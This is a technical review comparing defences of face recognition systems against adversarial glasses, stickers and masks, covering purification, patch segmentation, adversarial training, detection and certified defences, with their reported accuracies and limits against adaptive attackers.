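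*Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses activity inside the classifier to find the areas the classifier focuses on, then adds strong noise there and weak noise elsewhere. The diffusion model first repaints the areas with strong noise to fit their surroundings, then cleans the whole image. On ImageNet images with faint adversarial changes, accuracy was 60%, compared with 48% for the best setting of DiffPure. On unaltered images, it was 74.5%, compared with 72.9%.

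The idea seems well suited to accessories, because it allows strong noise to be applied to a small area. But Pei and colleagues designed and tested it for faint changes to pictures of objects and house numbers. Their strong noise level on ImageNet was 0.4. If the two scales are comparable, glasses would need a higher setting, because Wei and colleagues still saw patches survive at 0.5. The choice of region also brings back the problem with saliency. On a face, the recogniser probably concentrates on the eyes, and strong noise there would replace real eyes with invented ones.

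### Repainting only the patch

Wei and colleagues turned the weakness of diffusion purification into a way of finding patches. Adversarial patterns look so unlike natural pictures that a diffusion model restores them inconsistently, while the rest of the image comes out much the same each time. Their defence, an extension of *DIFFender* (2023), works in four steps:

1. Add noise at a level of 0.5 and let the diffusion model predict the clean image twice, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt.
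2. Average the difference between the two predictions over three rounds.
3. Mark the areas where the difference is large, and widen them slightly so that no edge of the patch remains.
4. Let the diffusion model repaint the marked areas to match their surroundings.

The first step uses a quick single-step prediction. Only images with a suspected patch need the slow repainting, which makes the method several times more efficient than DiffPure. Wei and colleagues improved the prompts with just eight attacked images of objects and didn't adjust anything for faces.

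They tested two attacks on FaceNet. One used Li and Ji's patch generator, and the other placed natural-looking stickers, such as cartoon figures, where they did the most harm. Repainting raised accuracy from 56.3% to 81.1% against the generated patches and from 42.8% to 60.7% against the stickers, with no loss on unaltered faces. It recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to the patches and 31% of that lost to the stickers. Segment and Complete did nearly as well on the generated patches (77.3%) but hardly helped against the stickers (43.2%), presumably because it didn't recognise them as patches.

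Both attacks were fairly weak, since the undefended network still recognised around half of the faces. Wei and colleagues also photographed real patches on ten kinds of object. In photographs taken from the front, the defence raised accuracy from 29% to 81%, which suggests that it can cope with printing and a real camera. They don't report a similar test on people.

The method also depends on familiar kinds of images. When Wei and colleagues applied the original version to unaltered infrared images of pedestrians, a detector that had previously missed none of the people missed 42% of them. An adapted version reduced this to 7%. Face recognition systems that use infrared cameras would probably need a similar adaptation.

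### Real features and invented ones

Repainted skin can look convincing without showing the real person. Suppose that the software ignores the covered pixels completely. It then has only the visible part of the photograph, v, and some random noise, z, from which to draw the new region r. A basic result in information theory gives

I(identity; v, r) ≤ I(identity; v),

where I measures how much an observation reveals about who the person is. The repainted photograph therefore can't reveal more about the wearer than the visible part already did. An invented eyebrow may be a good guess, because the model knows which eyebrows tend to go with which faces, but it isn't evidence.

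Repainting can still improve recognition if the recogniser handles holes badly. On object photographs, Wei and colleagues found that repainting areas instead of blanking them raised accuracy under attack by four to six percentage points on one network and by one to four on another. On faces, the *RADAP* figures suggest that a recogniser can gain much more from being trained to cope with holes, which also avoids adding invented features. These gains come from different tests, though, and a direct comparison on the same faces would be more convincing.

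Invented features could also cause false acceptances, because the repainted area might resemble another enrolled person or the model might give many people similar, average-looking features. Zhou and colleagues' result is mildly reassuring, since the system correctly separated all the unaltered different-person pairs after redrawing them, compared with 99.2% before. Wei and colleagues report only accuracy for faces, so it is unclear how repainting a single region affects false acceptances.

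Digital glasses removal applies the same idea to one item. The software finds the frames and paints skin and eyebrows over them. A remover that recognises glasses by their shape could avoid the guesswork of saliency masking, and repainting only the frames would leave the eyes unchanged. In the *RADAP* test, a suitably trained network still recognised 89% to 91% of people when the software blanked the frames exactly, so a good remover might achieve a similar rate. The results for repainting faces come from tests on faint changes, patches and stickers, so they are only indirect evidence about adversarial frames. Software designed for plain frames might fail on the bright colours of adversarial ones.

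A glasses remover would also change the photographs of everyone who wears ordinary glasses. If their templates were made from photographs with glasses and the new images have none, their match scores could fall. The operator could avoid much of this by running the remover on the enrolment photographs too, just as Zolfi and colleagues added drawn masks to their templates.

### Rejecting the image

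A system can also refuse to make a decision when it detects an adversarial item. It then doesn't have to restore the hidden features or find the item's exact edge. Xie, Luo and Lu (2023), in *A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems*, trained such a detector on simulated adversarial hats and glasses. It cuts each photograph into nine pieces at random positions, examines them separately and rejects the photograph if any piece looks suspicious. An attacker therefore has to make every piece look harmless without knowing where the cuts will fall.

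They compared it with detectors that examine the whole photograph at once. The table shows how often adversarial glasses went undetected.

| What the attacker knows | Whole photograph | Nine random pieces |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser | 0% | 0% |
| Also the detection method | 3% to 19% | 0% to 0.6% |
| Also the exact detector | 99% | 37% |

Detection was easy when attackers did not try to evade it, as Sharif and colleagues had also found in 2019. Cutting up the photograph helped a great deal against attackers who knew the method but did not have the detector. When attackers had the detector, it missed 37% of glasses and 59% of hats. If each attempt with glasses had an independent 37% chance of success, an attacker with three tries would get past the detector about 75% of the time, so a door system would have to block further attempts after very few rejections.

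The random cuts can also lead the detector to reject honest users. One version rejected 3 of 526 ordinary photographs in one test and 7 in another, presumably because the cuts fell differently. When Xie and colleagues trained a detector on one collection of faces and tested it on another, it rejected up to 3.75% of ordinary photographs. They cite an earlier detector that caught 85% of adversarial glasses but wrongly flagged 9.91% of ordinary images, which would be unacceptable at a busy entrance. Xie and colleagues don't give separate figures for people in ordinary glasses. Plain frames probably cause few alarms, because some of the harmless training photographs are likely to include them, but colourful designer frames could look much like an attack.

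The usefulness of rejecting an image depends on the attacker's goal. An impersonator at a door fails because the door stays shut. A dodger walking past a surveillance camera still succeeds, because they only need the system not to name them. However, the rejection does reveal that someone may be hiding their identity, so a guard could stop the person and ask them to take the glasses off.

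## Which approach does better against the same attacks?

In Li and Ji's ten-person test, a network trained with DOA still recognised 86% of people in simulated glasses. *RADAP*, which Liu and colleagues released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024, reports only 3% for DOA. The two tests used different networks, numbers of people, image sizes and attack settings. Because results for a single defence can differ this much, recovery rates from separate papers can't show which of two defences is better.

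Ranking defences requires testing them on the same faces against the same attacks. Liu and colleagues ran such a test with three kinds of accessory, and Yang and colleagues ran another with glasses. Each team was also presenting its own defence, so the results for competing defences call for some caution.

### How RADAP works

RADAP uses a separate network, the segmenter, to find the adversarial pattern. RADAP then blanks the pattern and passes the rest of the face to a recogniser trained to handle missing regions. The method therefore combines training with preprocessing. Only the segmenter is trained on adversarial patterns, whereas DOA trains the recogniser on them.

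Liu and colleagues first train the recogniser on faces with irregular areas hidden. To draw these areas, the software adds up random waves of many frequencies into a cloudy grey image:

G = Norm( Re( IDFT( Z / f^δ ) ) ).

Z is a grid of random complex numbers, one for each wave, and f is the wave's frequency. Dividing by f^δ weakens the high-frequency waves, so the clouds have smooth outlines. The inverse discrete Fourier transform (IDFT) adds the waves together, Re keeps the real part, and Norm rescales the brightness. The software then hides the brightest pixels. The hidden share varies at random from none of the image to all of it.

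The same method produces shapes for the segmenter's training data, this time covering 2% to 30% of the image. PGD fills each shape with a dodging pattern computed against the new recogniser. The number of PGD rounds varies at random from 1 to 1,000, so the training data includes both weak and strong patterns.

The segmenter learns to label each pixel as pattern or face, and mistakes near the edge of a pattern count more:

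loss = − average of e^(β·g) · [ M log M̂ + (1 − M) log(1 − M̂) ].

M is 1 for pattern pixels and 0 elsewhere, M̂ is the segmenter's estimate, and g measures how abruptly M changes around the pixel. Liu and colleagues set β to 1. The weight is then 1 far from any edge, where g is 0, and about 55 beside a straight vertical edge, where their formula gives a g of 4. This should help with glasses, because most of a thin frame lies close to an edge.

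The last part, split-and-fill, is meant to protect the segmenter from attackers who try to mislead it too. The software divides the 112 by 112 pixel image into 64 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. If the segmenter has marked more than 14 of the 196 pixels in a square, the software blanks the whole square; otherwise it blanks nothing in that square. If an attacker's pattern fills a square, the segmenter has to miss at least 182 of the pixels for the square to stay visible.

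### Results on 100 familiar people

The main test is the closed-set test with 100 people, which also produced the earlier figures for filters and segmentation. The recogniser was MobileFaceNet, a small network designed for phones. The attackers knew the network but did not account for any preprocessing, and they ran 100 rounds of PGD with colour changes limited to 30% of the range. The competing defences included DOA and PatchCleanser, which covers different parts of the image in turn and compares the recogniser's outputs.

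Each pair of figures in the table gives the accuracy under dodging and then under impersonation.

| Defence | No attack | Glasses | Stickers | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOA | 80.1% | 3.2% / 29.2% | 24.6% / 63.7% | 1.2% / 16.4% |
| JPEG compression | 88.6% | 30.0% / 57.0% | 32.4% / 56.7% | 0.0% / 11.4% |
| Local gradients smoothing | 87.6% | 47.3% / 68.0% | 60.8% / 77.7% | 13.4% / 43.7% |
| PatchCleanser | 92.7% | 5.2% / 30.7% | 63.2% / 68.1% | 0.4% / 20.6% |
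| Segment and Complete | 93.0% | 30.8% / 62.0% | 90.7% / 90.8% | 79.2% / 80.1% |
| RADAP without split-and-fill | 94.0% | 91.4% / 91.4% | 92.6% / 92.6% | 87.5% / 87.5% |
| RADAP | 94.0% | 84.7% / 84.9% | 91.3% / 91.3% | 83.6% / 84.2% |

DOA did worst against glasses in both dodging and impersonation attacks, and against stickers in dodging attacks. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by nine percentage points compared with an undefended network (89.4%). RADAP did about equally well against dodging and impersonation, presumably because it hides the pattern whatever its purpose. The impersonation figures measure how often the system recognised the real wearer, not how often it mistook the wearer for the chosen target, which matters more when the system controls entry.

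RADAP's lead over Segment and Complete depends on the shape of the item. It is less than two points for stickers, but 54 to 61 points for dodging with glasses.

### How fair was the test?

Liu and colleagues don't report DOA's training settings, such as the size of its rectangles or the number of PGD rounds. Their 3% is suspiciously far below Li and Ji's result, especially as their attackers had less freedom over the colours. But DOA also failed to stop dodging in Cohen and Sharif's infrared test, and about 80% of dodging attempts beat it in Arvinte and colleagues' test. Poor training may have made Liu and colleagues' result worse, but better training probably wouldn't have made DOA match RADAP.

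The defences compared with RADAP also didn't all use the same recogniser. Segment and Complete's figures match those for a network trained on faces with rectangles cut out. The two filters probably used an ordinary network, since their accuracy on unaltered photographs is slightly below that of the undefended network. When Liu and colleagues combined Segment and Complete with RADAP's own recogniser, the combination reached 92.5% on stickers and 83.5% on masks, about as good as the full RADAP, but only 29.5% on glasses. So against attackers who ignore the defence, RADAP's segmenter and split-and-fill step offer a clear advantage mainly on thin or irregular shapes.

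RADAP had another advantage, because its segmenter was trained on PGD patterns computed on the same network design. Liu and colleagues checked how much this mattered by testing three other networks and three other attack methods. Against dodging with glasses, RADAP's accuracy stayed between 85% and 90%, or between 90% and 94% without split-and-fill. Liu and colleagues describe the other attack methods as stronger, but DOA, PatchCleanser and Segment and Complete all recognised more people in glasses under them than under the standard attack. DOA reached 4% to 13% under these attacks and was not included in the test on other networks.

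All the accessories were digital, and neither team tested mask substitution. Zolfi and colleagues tested that defence on real corridor videos and reported 57.3%, so their result can't be ranked against RADAP's 84% on digitally drawn masks.

### Training and removal, separately and together

Liu and colleagues also tested the parts of RADAP separately. The table shows accuracy under dodging, without split-and-fill.

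| Training of the recogniser | Pattern removed? | Glasses | Stickers | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Irregular areas hidden | No | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary photographs | Yes | 63.8% | 83.0% | 61.9% |
| Rectangles hidden | Yes | 88.6% | 90.9% | 83.1% |
| Irregular areas hidden | Yes | 91.4% | 92.6% | 87.5% |

Training on faces with hidden areas gave almost no protection by itself. A network can learn to recognise a face without seeing the eyes and still be misled by a pattern placed over them. The training helped only after the software had removed the pattern.

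The results in the last three rows are almost the same as when the software blanked exactly the pixels the attacker had changed, so the segmenter was nearly perfect in this test. With the recogniser trained on irregular areas, a simpler segmenter, trained on rectangular patterns without extra weight on the edges, gave 78.6% on glasses. Adding only the edge weighting raised this to 90.6%, and switching only to irregular patterns raised it to 91.2%. Making both changes gave 91.4%, so either one alone would have been nearly enough.

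The simpler segmenter's results also help to explain why Segment and Complete does so badly on glasses. The same recogniser recognised 79% of people in glasses with the simpler segmenter, against 30% with Segment and Complete. Training on rectangles therefore doesn't prevent a segmenter from finding frames fairly well. The completion step is the more likely cause, as it may extend the blanked area from the frames over the eyes.

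### Results on open-set systems

For open-set systems, Liu and colleagues reused the segmenter they had trained on the closed-set task and tested it with five recognisers, three of which were versions of MobileFaceNet. The table gives the range, across all five, of the share of genuine matches accepted at a false acceptance rate of one in a thousand.

| Defence | No attack | Glasses | Stickers | Mask |
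|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 90–98% | 7–91% | 38–94% | 0–77% |
| Local gradients smoothing | 89–99% | 29–97% | 88–99% | 50–93% |
| Segment and Complete | 98–100% | 0–6% | 97–100% | 38–86% |
| RADAP without split-and-fill | 98–100% | 80–99% | 97–100% | 66–96% |
| RADAP | 98–100% | 73–98% | 97–99% | 67–93% |

The choice of recogniser greatly affected the results. With RADAP, the three small MobileFaceNet versions matched 67% to 68% of people in masks, while Swin-T, a larger network of a different design, matched 93%. With smoothing alone, Swin-T matched 97% of people in glasses, more than any MobileFaceNet version did with RADAP. Unless the attack on Swin-T was weak, an operator might gain as much from a better recogniser as from a better defence.

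Liu and colleagues left DOA out of this test, so it can't show whether adversarial training or removal works better on open-set systems. They also don't separate dodging from impersonation.

### Attackers who know about the defence

A segmenter is a neural network too, so an attacker can compute a pattern that misleads it and the recogniser together. One obstacle is the final cutoff, which labels each pixel as either pattern or face and gives PGD no useful gradient to follow. Liu and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation while computing the attack. For the two filters, they calculated the gradients as if the filter left the image unchanged. These are the accuracies under dodging:

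| Defence | Glasses | Stickers | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOA | 3.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% |
| JPEG compression | 1.3% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Local gradients smoothing | 18.1% | 25.1% | 0.0% |
| PatchCleanser | 5.2% | 63.2% | 0.4% |
| Segment and Complete | 14.4% | 88.9% | 69.8% |
| RADAP without split-and-fill | 16.5% | 71.9% | 4.6% |
| RADAP | 82.9% | 91.2% | 81.8% |

DOA's figures are unchanged because it has no preprocessing step for the attacker to take into account. Without split-and-fill, RADAP's accuracy fell from 91% to 16% on glasses and from 87% to 5% on masks. With it, accuracy fell by less than two points. When attackers don't know about the defence, split-and-fill lowers accuracy on glasses by nearly seven points because it hides more of the face, but the protection seems worth that loss.

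However, the attack may not have been the strongest possible. Liu and colleagues describe a smooth approximation of the segmenter's cutoff, but they don't mention one for the count inside each square. An attacker who also optimised against the count might keep more squares just below the limit. Liu and colleagues also advise adjusting the size of the squares to the application, because large squares hide too much of the face and small ones leave parts of the pattern visible.

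### A second comparison, on glasses

Yang and colleagues' test of DOA on ArcFace also included several preprocessing defences, but not RADAP. It used 100 pairs of faces for each kind of attack, with the patterns placed on the glasses of 3D face models. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had already reported the same white-box figures for the rival defences in *Embodied Active Defense*, so the two papers amount to one test.

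PatchZero, one of the rivals, blanks the pixels that a segmenter marks but doesn't complete the shape. Yang and colleagues gave it the same segmenter as Segment and Complete, so any difference between them comes from the completion step. In the table, "noise" and "adversarial" refer to the patches they used to train this segmenter. The attack columns show success rates, so lower is better, and the ranges cover four white-box attack methods.

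| Defence | Correct without attack | Dodging | Dodging, defence known | Impersonation | Impersonation, defence known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 90% | 88–99% | 100% | 93–100% | 100% |
| Local gradients smoothing | 84% | 49–78% | 79% | 5–34% | 49% |
| Segment and Complete, adversarial | 81% | 79–86% | 86% | 3–22% | 52% |
| PatchZero, noise | 88% | 7–58% | 90% | 4–59% | 93% |
| PatchZero, adversarial | 86% | 6–20% | 98% | 3–27% | 99% |
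| DOA | 80% | 67–96% | 96% | 90–97% | 97% |
| Moving camera | 89% | 1–14% | 14% | 1–7% | 7% |

The moving camera is Yang and colleagues' own defence. Among the methods that need only one photograph, PatchZero with the adversarially trained segmenter was clearly the best against attackers who didn't know about it. It also made fewer errors than DOA on unaltered faces. Attackers who knew about PatchZero succeeded almost every time, much as they did against RADAP without split-and-fill. DOA was only weakly trained in this test, so its result probably understates how well it can work.

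The completion step made dodging easier but impersonation harder. It raised the success rate of dodging from 6–20% to 79–86%. Yang and colleagues explain that it often covers the eyes and nose, which leaves the recogniser too little of the face to identify the wearer. This supports the explanation for Segment and Complete's poor results on glasses in the *RADAP* test. But when attackers knew about the defence, completion cut the success rate of impersonation from 99% to 52%. Blanking a generous area around a pattern is therefore more useful for keeping impersonators out than for recognising people who want to avoid identification.

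However, removal did worse than DOA when attackers computed the glasses on a network other than the recogniser. In tests with two such networks, dodging succeeded 51% and 48% of the time against PatchZero with the adversarially trained segmenter, compared with 30% and 31% against DOA and 44% and 35% without any defence. With about 100 pairs per test, the gap of roughly 20 points between PatchZero and DOA is unlikely to be chance. An attacker without access to the recogniser would have to use another network, so DOA did better in a fairly realistic situation. Yang and colleagues don't explain the result.

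Wei and colleagues compared only preprocessing defences. Besides those already discussed, they tested Jedi, which also locates and removes patches. With Jedi, FaceNet recognised 74% of faces with generated patches and 44% of those with natural-looking stickers. Results with Segment and Complete were almost identical, so Jedi isn't the only remover that has difficulty with inconspicuous stickers.

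### What the defences cost

Yang and colleagues also measured computing costs, all on the same type of graphics card.

| Defence | Training (hours on one card) | Processing per image |
|---|---|---|
| DOA | 376 | 8.1 ms |
| JPEG compression | none | 9.7 ms |
| Moving camera | 188 | 11.5 ms |
| PatchZero | 104 | 11.9 ms |
| Local gradients smoothing | none | 26.2 ms |
| Segment and Complete | 104 | 26.4 ms |

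DOA took the longest to train but adds no processing time afterwards, so each image takes only the 8.1 milliseconds or so that the recogniser itself needs. One card could process about 123 faces per second with DOA, 84 with PatchZero and 38 with Segment and Complete. The difference hardly matters at an office door, but it could at a busy railway station. The figure for the moving camera appears to cover one view, so 16 views would take about 0.18 seconds, plus the time to move the camera.

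The 376 hours are for DOA with only ten rounds of PGD. Its developers used 50 rounds in some of their tests, and training with that many would require more than four times as many gradient calculations per update. Fewer passes through the data could offset some of this increase.

Liu and colleagues give no timings for RADAP. Its processing time is probably similar to PatchZero's, because both run one segmenter before the recogniser, and split-and-fill only counts pixels. Hiding parts of the training photographs adds very little work. Computing patterns with up to 1,000 rounds of PGD takes much more computation, but the developers do this after the recogniser is finished, so they could compute the patterns once and reuse them.

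Neither team measured how much work it takes to replace stored templates. Retraining changes the embeddings that a network produces, so an operator who adopts DOA has to recompute every template from the enrolment photographs. If the operator has not kept these, everyone has to enrol again. Existing templates remain valid if a segmenter is placed in front of an unchanged recogniser. The full RADAP system also retrains the recogniser, so it requires new templates. An operator could install the segmenter first and replace the recogniser at the next planned upgrade. In the closed-set test, the segmenter alone restored recognition for 64% of people in glasses.

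## What if the accessory is made for one person or designed around the defence?

Zolfi and colleagues printed a mask with a universal pattern, which they computed without any defence in mind. An attacker could go further and compute a separate pattern for each wearer, or take the defence into account. Both produce a pattern that the operator has never seen. Tailoring the pattern to the wearer mainly threatens a defence that has learned to recognise particular patterns, whereas an attacker who knows the defence can look for weaknesses in any kind of defence.

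### How much does tailoring help an attacker?

Tong and colleagues divided their 100 test photographs, one per person, into groups and computed one pattern for each group, so a pattern for a group of 20 had to work for all 20 people. The networks were closed-set and undefended, and the attackers had full access to them. The table shows how often dodging succeeded.

| Photographs sharing a pattern | Glasses, 1 | Glasses, 10 | Glasses, 20 | Mask, 1 | Mask, 10 | Mask, 20 |
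|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 99% | 52% | 23% | 100% | 88% | 56% |
| FaceNet | 100% | 100% | 62% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 100% | 44% | 8% | 99% | 90% | 67% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 99% | 38% | 7% | 99% | 81% | 72% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 98% | 19% | 2% | 99% | 90% | 67% |

Glasses lost most of their effect on four of the five networks when 20 people had to share a pattern, while masks still worked more than half the time on all five. (The mask figures for the smallest and largest ArcFace networks are identical, so one row may be a copying error.)

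The masks' larger area can't be the whole reason. The stickers in the same test were not much smaller than the masks, yet with 20 photographs per pattern they did worse than the much smaller glasses on every network, presumably because of their position on the face. The masks' coarse blocks of colour may also work better across different faces than fine patterns do, though Tong and colleagues didn't test this.

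On an open-set version of VGGFace, glasses, stickers and masks each succeeded every time, even when 20 photographs shared one pattern. A tailor-made item would therefore not have improved a dodger's chances against that system.

Tong and colleagues tested each shared pattern on the same photographs they had used to compute it, so these figures don't show how well it would work for a new wearer. The first column for each item probably also overstates what a tailor-made printed item could do, because each pattern in that column was made for a single photograph, while a real accessory would have to work in many poses and under changing light.

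Zolfi and colleagues tested their universal mask on new people. It brought the average similarity score down to about 0.1, and masks tailored to each person lowered it by only another 0.1 or so. Both averages are far below the 0.38 that the corridor system required for a match, so without a defence the extra 0.1 would rarely change the outcome. It could matter if a defence partly restores the scores. If a filter raised every score by 0.3, for example, the average wearer of the universal mask would score about 0.4 and match, but the average wearer of a tailored mask would score about 0.3 and not match. The researchers never printed the tailored masks, so the comparison covers only digital images, and it includes only white-box attacks.

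Tailoring probably matters more for impersonation, where the pattern has to make each wearer match one particular template. In 2021, Tong and colleagues called effective universal impersonation an open problem, but it is possible. In an earlier test by Arvinte and colleagues, a network without adversarial training did little better than guessing against glasses patterns shared by many wearers.

### Which defences should variety hurt?

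If many people wear the same universal mask, developers need only one copy to add the pattern to the training data or teach a detector to spot it. One copy is not enough when masks are tailor-made, because each wearer has a different pattern. Zolfi and colleagues say this variation makes tailor-made masks harder to detect.

How much this weakens a defence probably depends on what the defence has learned. A network that has memorised a fixed collection of masks would probably fail against new ones. But DOA networks, which are trained on new patterns in every batch, still recognised most people in Li and Ji's test, where each photograph had its own glasses pattern. Varied accessories therefore need not defeat a defence whose training was also varied.

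Mask substitution shouldn't depend on the pattern at all. The image that reaches the recogniser is

z = (1 − B) · x′ + B · b,

where x′ is the photograph of the person in the adversarial mask, b is the drawn blue mask, and B is a grid with ones where the software draws and zeros elsewhere. (Real drawing software blends and shades a little, which doesn't affect the argument.) Wherever B is 1, the formula multiplies the photograph by zero. If the drawn mask covers every pixel of the worn one, z is the same for a universal pattern, a tailor-made pattern and plain white cloth. The recogniser then can't react to the difference, because it never receives it.

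This argument still needs a test, which Zolfi and colleagues could run with little extra work because they already have the tailor-made masks and the drawing software. It also assumes that B stays the same whatever the mask looks like, and an attacker who knows about the defence has a reason to look for a mask that changes B.

### Why knowledge of the defence changes the result

Tong and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have broken many of the defences proposed for face recognition, and cite a 2020 study of such attacks by Tramèr and colleagues. A simple inequality explains why the original tests of these defences looked so much better. Let T be the preprocessing step, and let p* be the pattern that works best against the recogniser S on its own. Then

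ℓ( S(T(x + M·p*)), y ) ≤ max over p: ℓ( S(T(x + M·p)), y ).

The error when the attacker ignores the defence can never be larger than the error when the attacker chooses the pattern with the defence in mind. A test with uninformed attackers can therefore overstate the defence's strength but not understate it. Such a test may show that the filter removes patterns designed for an unfiltered system, while other patterns would pass through intact.

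The gap between the two sides can be enormous, as the tests of PatchZero and of RADAP without split-and-fill showed.

Adversarial training has no separate step that an attacker could overlook. Researchers normally compute the patterns for both training and testing on the network itself, so the ordinary test is already adaptive. This is why Tong and colleagues can describe adversarial training as a defence that adaptive attacks have not defeated. The description holds only for the kinds of change that the developers allowed for in training (the threat model). For DOA, these are rectangles of limited size, and masks often get past it.

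Not every attacker will know the defence. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), whose defence protects object-detection software, reports tests against attackers who know the defence and attackers who don't, and calls the uninformed attacker weaker but more realistic. That seems fair for someone who prints a pattern at home and walks past an unfamiliar camera, but less so when the defence is a product on open sale, which an attacker can buy and study. An operator who relies on secrecy also can't check whether attackers have learned how the defence works.

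### How preprocessing fares in recent tests

The broadest recent comparison, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), concludes that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, though some hold up much better than others. Segment and Complete and PAD both locate patches, but the first was easy to bypass while PAD was almost unaffected. According to the study, some defences look for properties that patches need to work, so suppressing those properties also weakens the attack.

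DIFFender, which repaints patches with a diffusion model, also resisted attacks fairly well. According to the study, this is because the model's randomness makes an adaptive attack harder to compute. This is a weaker reason for confidence because a more patient attacker might average out the randomness, so a good score could partly reflect how hard the researchers tried to break the defence.

In the *RADAP* test, Segment and Complete still recognised most people in adversarial stickers and masks when the attackers knew about the defence. The two studies used different tasks and attacks, so both results can be right. But a defence that survives one adaptive attack may still fail against another.

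Some attacks succeed without any knowledge of the defence. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tested patches that people rarely notice against six defences that find and remove patches, and between 78.6% and 100% of the attacks still succeeded on ImageNet photographs. Defences that search for conspicuous patches evidently work poorly against inconspicuous ones. Mask substitution has an advantage here because it relies on the mask's position on the face and doesn't need to find the pattern.

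### Where mask substitution could fail

An attacker who knows about substitution can't use the pixels that the drawn mask covers, but could still try to exploit the edges of the worn mask, the software that positions the drawn one, or the decision whether to draw it.

Even a small uncovered edge could matter. On a 112 by 112 pixel image, a strip three pixels high across the full width is 2.7% of the picture. The glasses in Arvinte and colleagues' test covered about the same share and misled the network that had no adversarial training. Their images and network were different, and a strip along the nose is less favourable to an attacker than the area around the eyes, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the risk.

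The blue mask's positioning is harder to secure. Zolfi and colleagues' software first finds facial landmarks, some of which lie under the worn mask. The landmark detector has to estimate these from what is visible, including the adversarial pattern. If the pattern shifts the estimated jawline, the blue mask shifts with it. In the corridor, substitution raised the recognition rate to that of real blue masks, so positioning must have worked in most frames. But Zolfi and colleagues designed that pattern to mislead the recogniser, and any effect on the landmark detector was accidental. Software that positions the mask using only the eyes and brows would depend less on the pattern, though it would probably fit the mask less precisely on a turned head.

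The system also has to detect the mask. Otherwise, the software does not replace it and the attack proceeds as though there were no defence. *Masked Faces with Faced Masks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested a detector on printed and re-photographed images of 20 faces. The detector found every plain mask but only 10% of those printed with the lower half of a face, although nobody physically wore the masks.

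An operator can avoid using the detector by drawing a blue mask on every face. This would reduce accuracy on bare faces, which the system would then probably recognise only about as often as masked ones.

A surveillance system could instead compare both versions of each face, with and without the drawn mask, and report a match if either exceeds the threshold. Bare-faced people would keep their usual score, and a dodger would have to defeat both comparisons. But strangers would also get a second chance to match. If each version has a false acceptance rate of 1%, the combined rate could reach 2%, so the operator would have to raise the threshold.

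The same rule would be a mistake for controlling a door, because an impersonator would need only one of the two versions to match, and the version without the drawn mask still contains the adversarial pattern. The door should therefore open only if both versions match, although this would turn away more honest visitors. These suggestions are untested, and the right choice depends on whether the operator worries more about dodging or impersonation.

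### Defences with a mathematical guarantee

Adaptive tests cannot prove that a defence is safe, since a better attack may always turn up. Certified defences can prove, for a particular image, that no patch up to a given size will change the correct answer, whatever its colours or position. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which this proof succeeds. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes it as a lower bound on accuracy under attack. The bound holds even against attackers who know everything about the system.

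The best-known method comes from Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *PatchCleanser*. It hides parts of the image behind blank rectangles, and works with any classifier:

1. Choose a set of rectangle positions such that, wherever a patch might be, at least one rectangle hides it completely.
2. Classify the image once with each rectangle in place. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
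3. If they disagree, take each version whose answer differs from the majority and add a second rectangle, trying every position in turn.
4. If one of these minority answers survives every second rectangle, return it. Otherwise, return the majority answer.

The guarantee applies to images that the classifier gets right with any two of the rectangles in place. If someone adds a patch to such an image, one rectangle, R, hides it completely. The version with R therefore gives the right answer, both on its own and with any second rectangle. A wrong minority answer fails the same check, because adding R as the second rectangle hides the patch and restores the right answer. If all the first answers agree, they must be right, because the version with R is among them. The proof doesn't depend on the patch's pattern, so knowing the defence doesn't help the attacker.

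On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues report 83.9% accuracy on unaltered images and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image.

### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report 75.5% certified accuracy in the same setting with only one round of rectangles, placed so that six of them cover each possible patch position. If the answers disagree, the system returns the one that appears exactly six times or, if there is none, the most common one.

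This rule seems to leave a gap. The six versions without the patch should give the right answer, but the attacker can influence all the others. If one of those also gives the right answer, perhaps because its rectangle hides half the patch, the right answer appears seven times and the system falls back on the most common answer, which may be wrong. Unless a further condition excludes this case, the 75.5% is not as firm a guarantee as PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

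Certified accuracy also depends heavily on how well the classifier handles missing regions. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to two ordinary traffic-sign networks and could certify only 1.7% and 4.8% of images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Training the networks on images with hidden regions raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, while accuracy on unaltered images, with the defence in place, fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The *RADAP* tests showed a similar benefit on faces.

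Under an actual patch attack, the two retrained networks classified 80.9% and 85.7% of images correctly, well above the certified figures, though that attack wasn't adapted to the defence. The study used 2,000 test images and trained each network only once, so the exact figures could shift. Certifying an image took 666 runs of the network, one for each combination of one or two rectangles from a set of 36. That many runs would be a heavy load for a live camera.

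### Why a face mask is too large

These guarantees cover small patches. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, a 2% square measures about 32 by 32 pixels. The masks in Tong and colleagues' test measured 80 by 160 pixels before fitting, more than twelve times that area.

A larger patch needs larger rectangles, as *PatchDEMUX* (2025) points out in extending PatchCleanser to images with several labels. Lyu and colleagues give the relation for one direction. To cover every position of a patch of length P in an image of length L, rectangles of length R must number at least

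N = L / (R − P), rounded up.

With a patch of 32 pixels and rectangles of 48, an image 224 pixels wide needs 14 positions. Rectangles only slightly longer than the patch would leave more of the image visible, but the defence would need many more of them. Rectangles shorter than the patch can't cover all of it.

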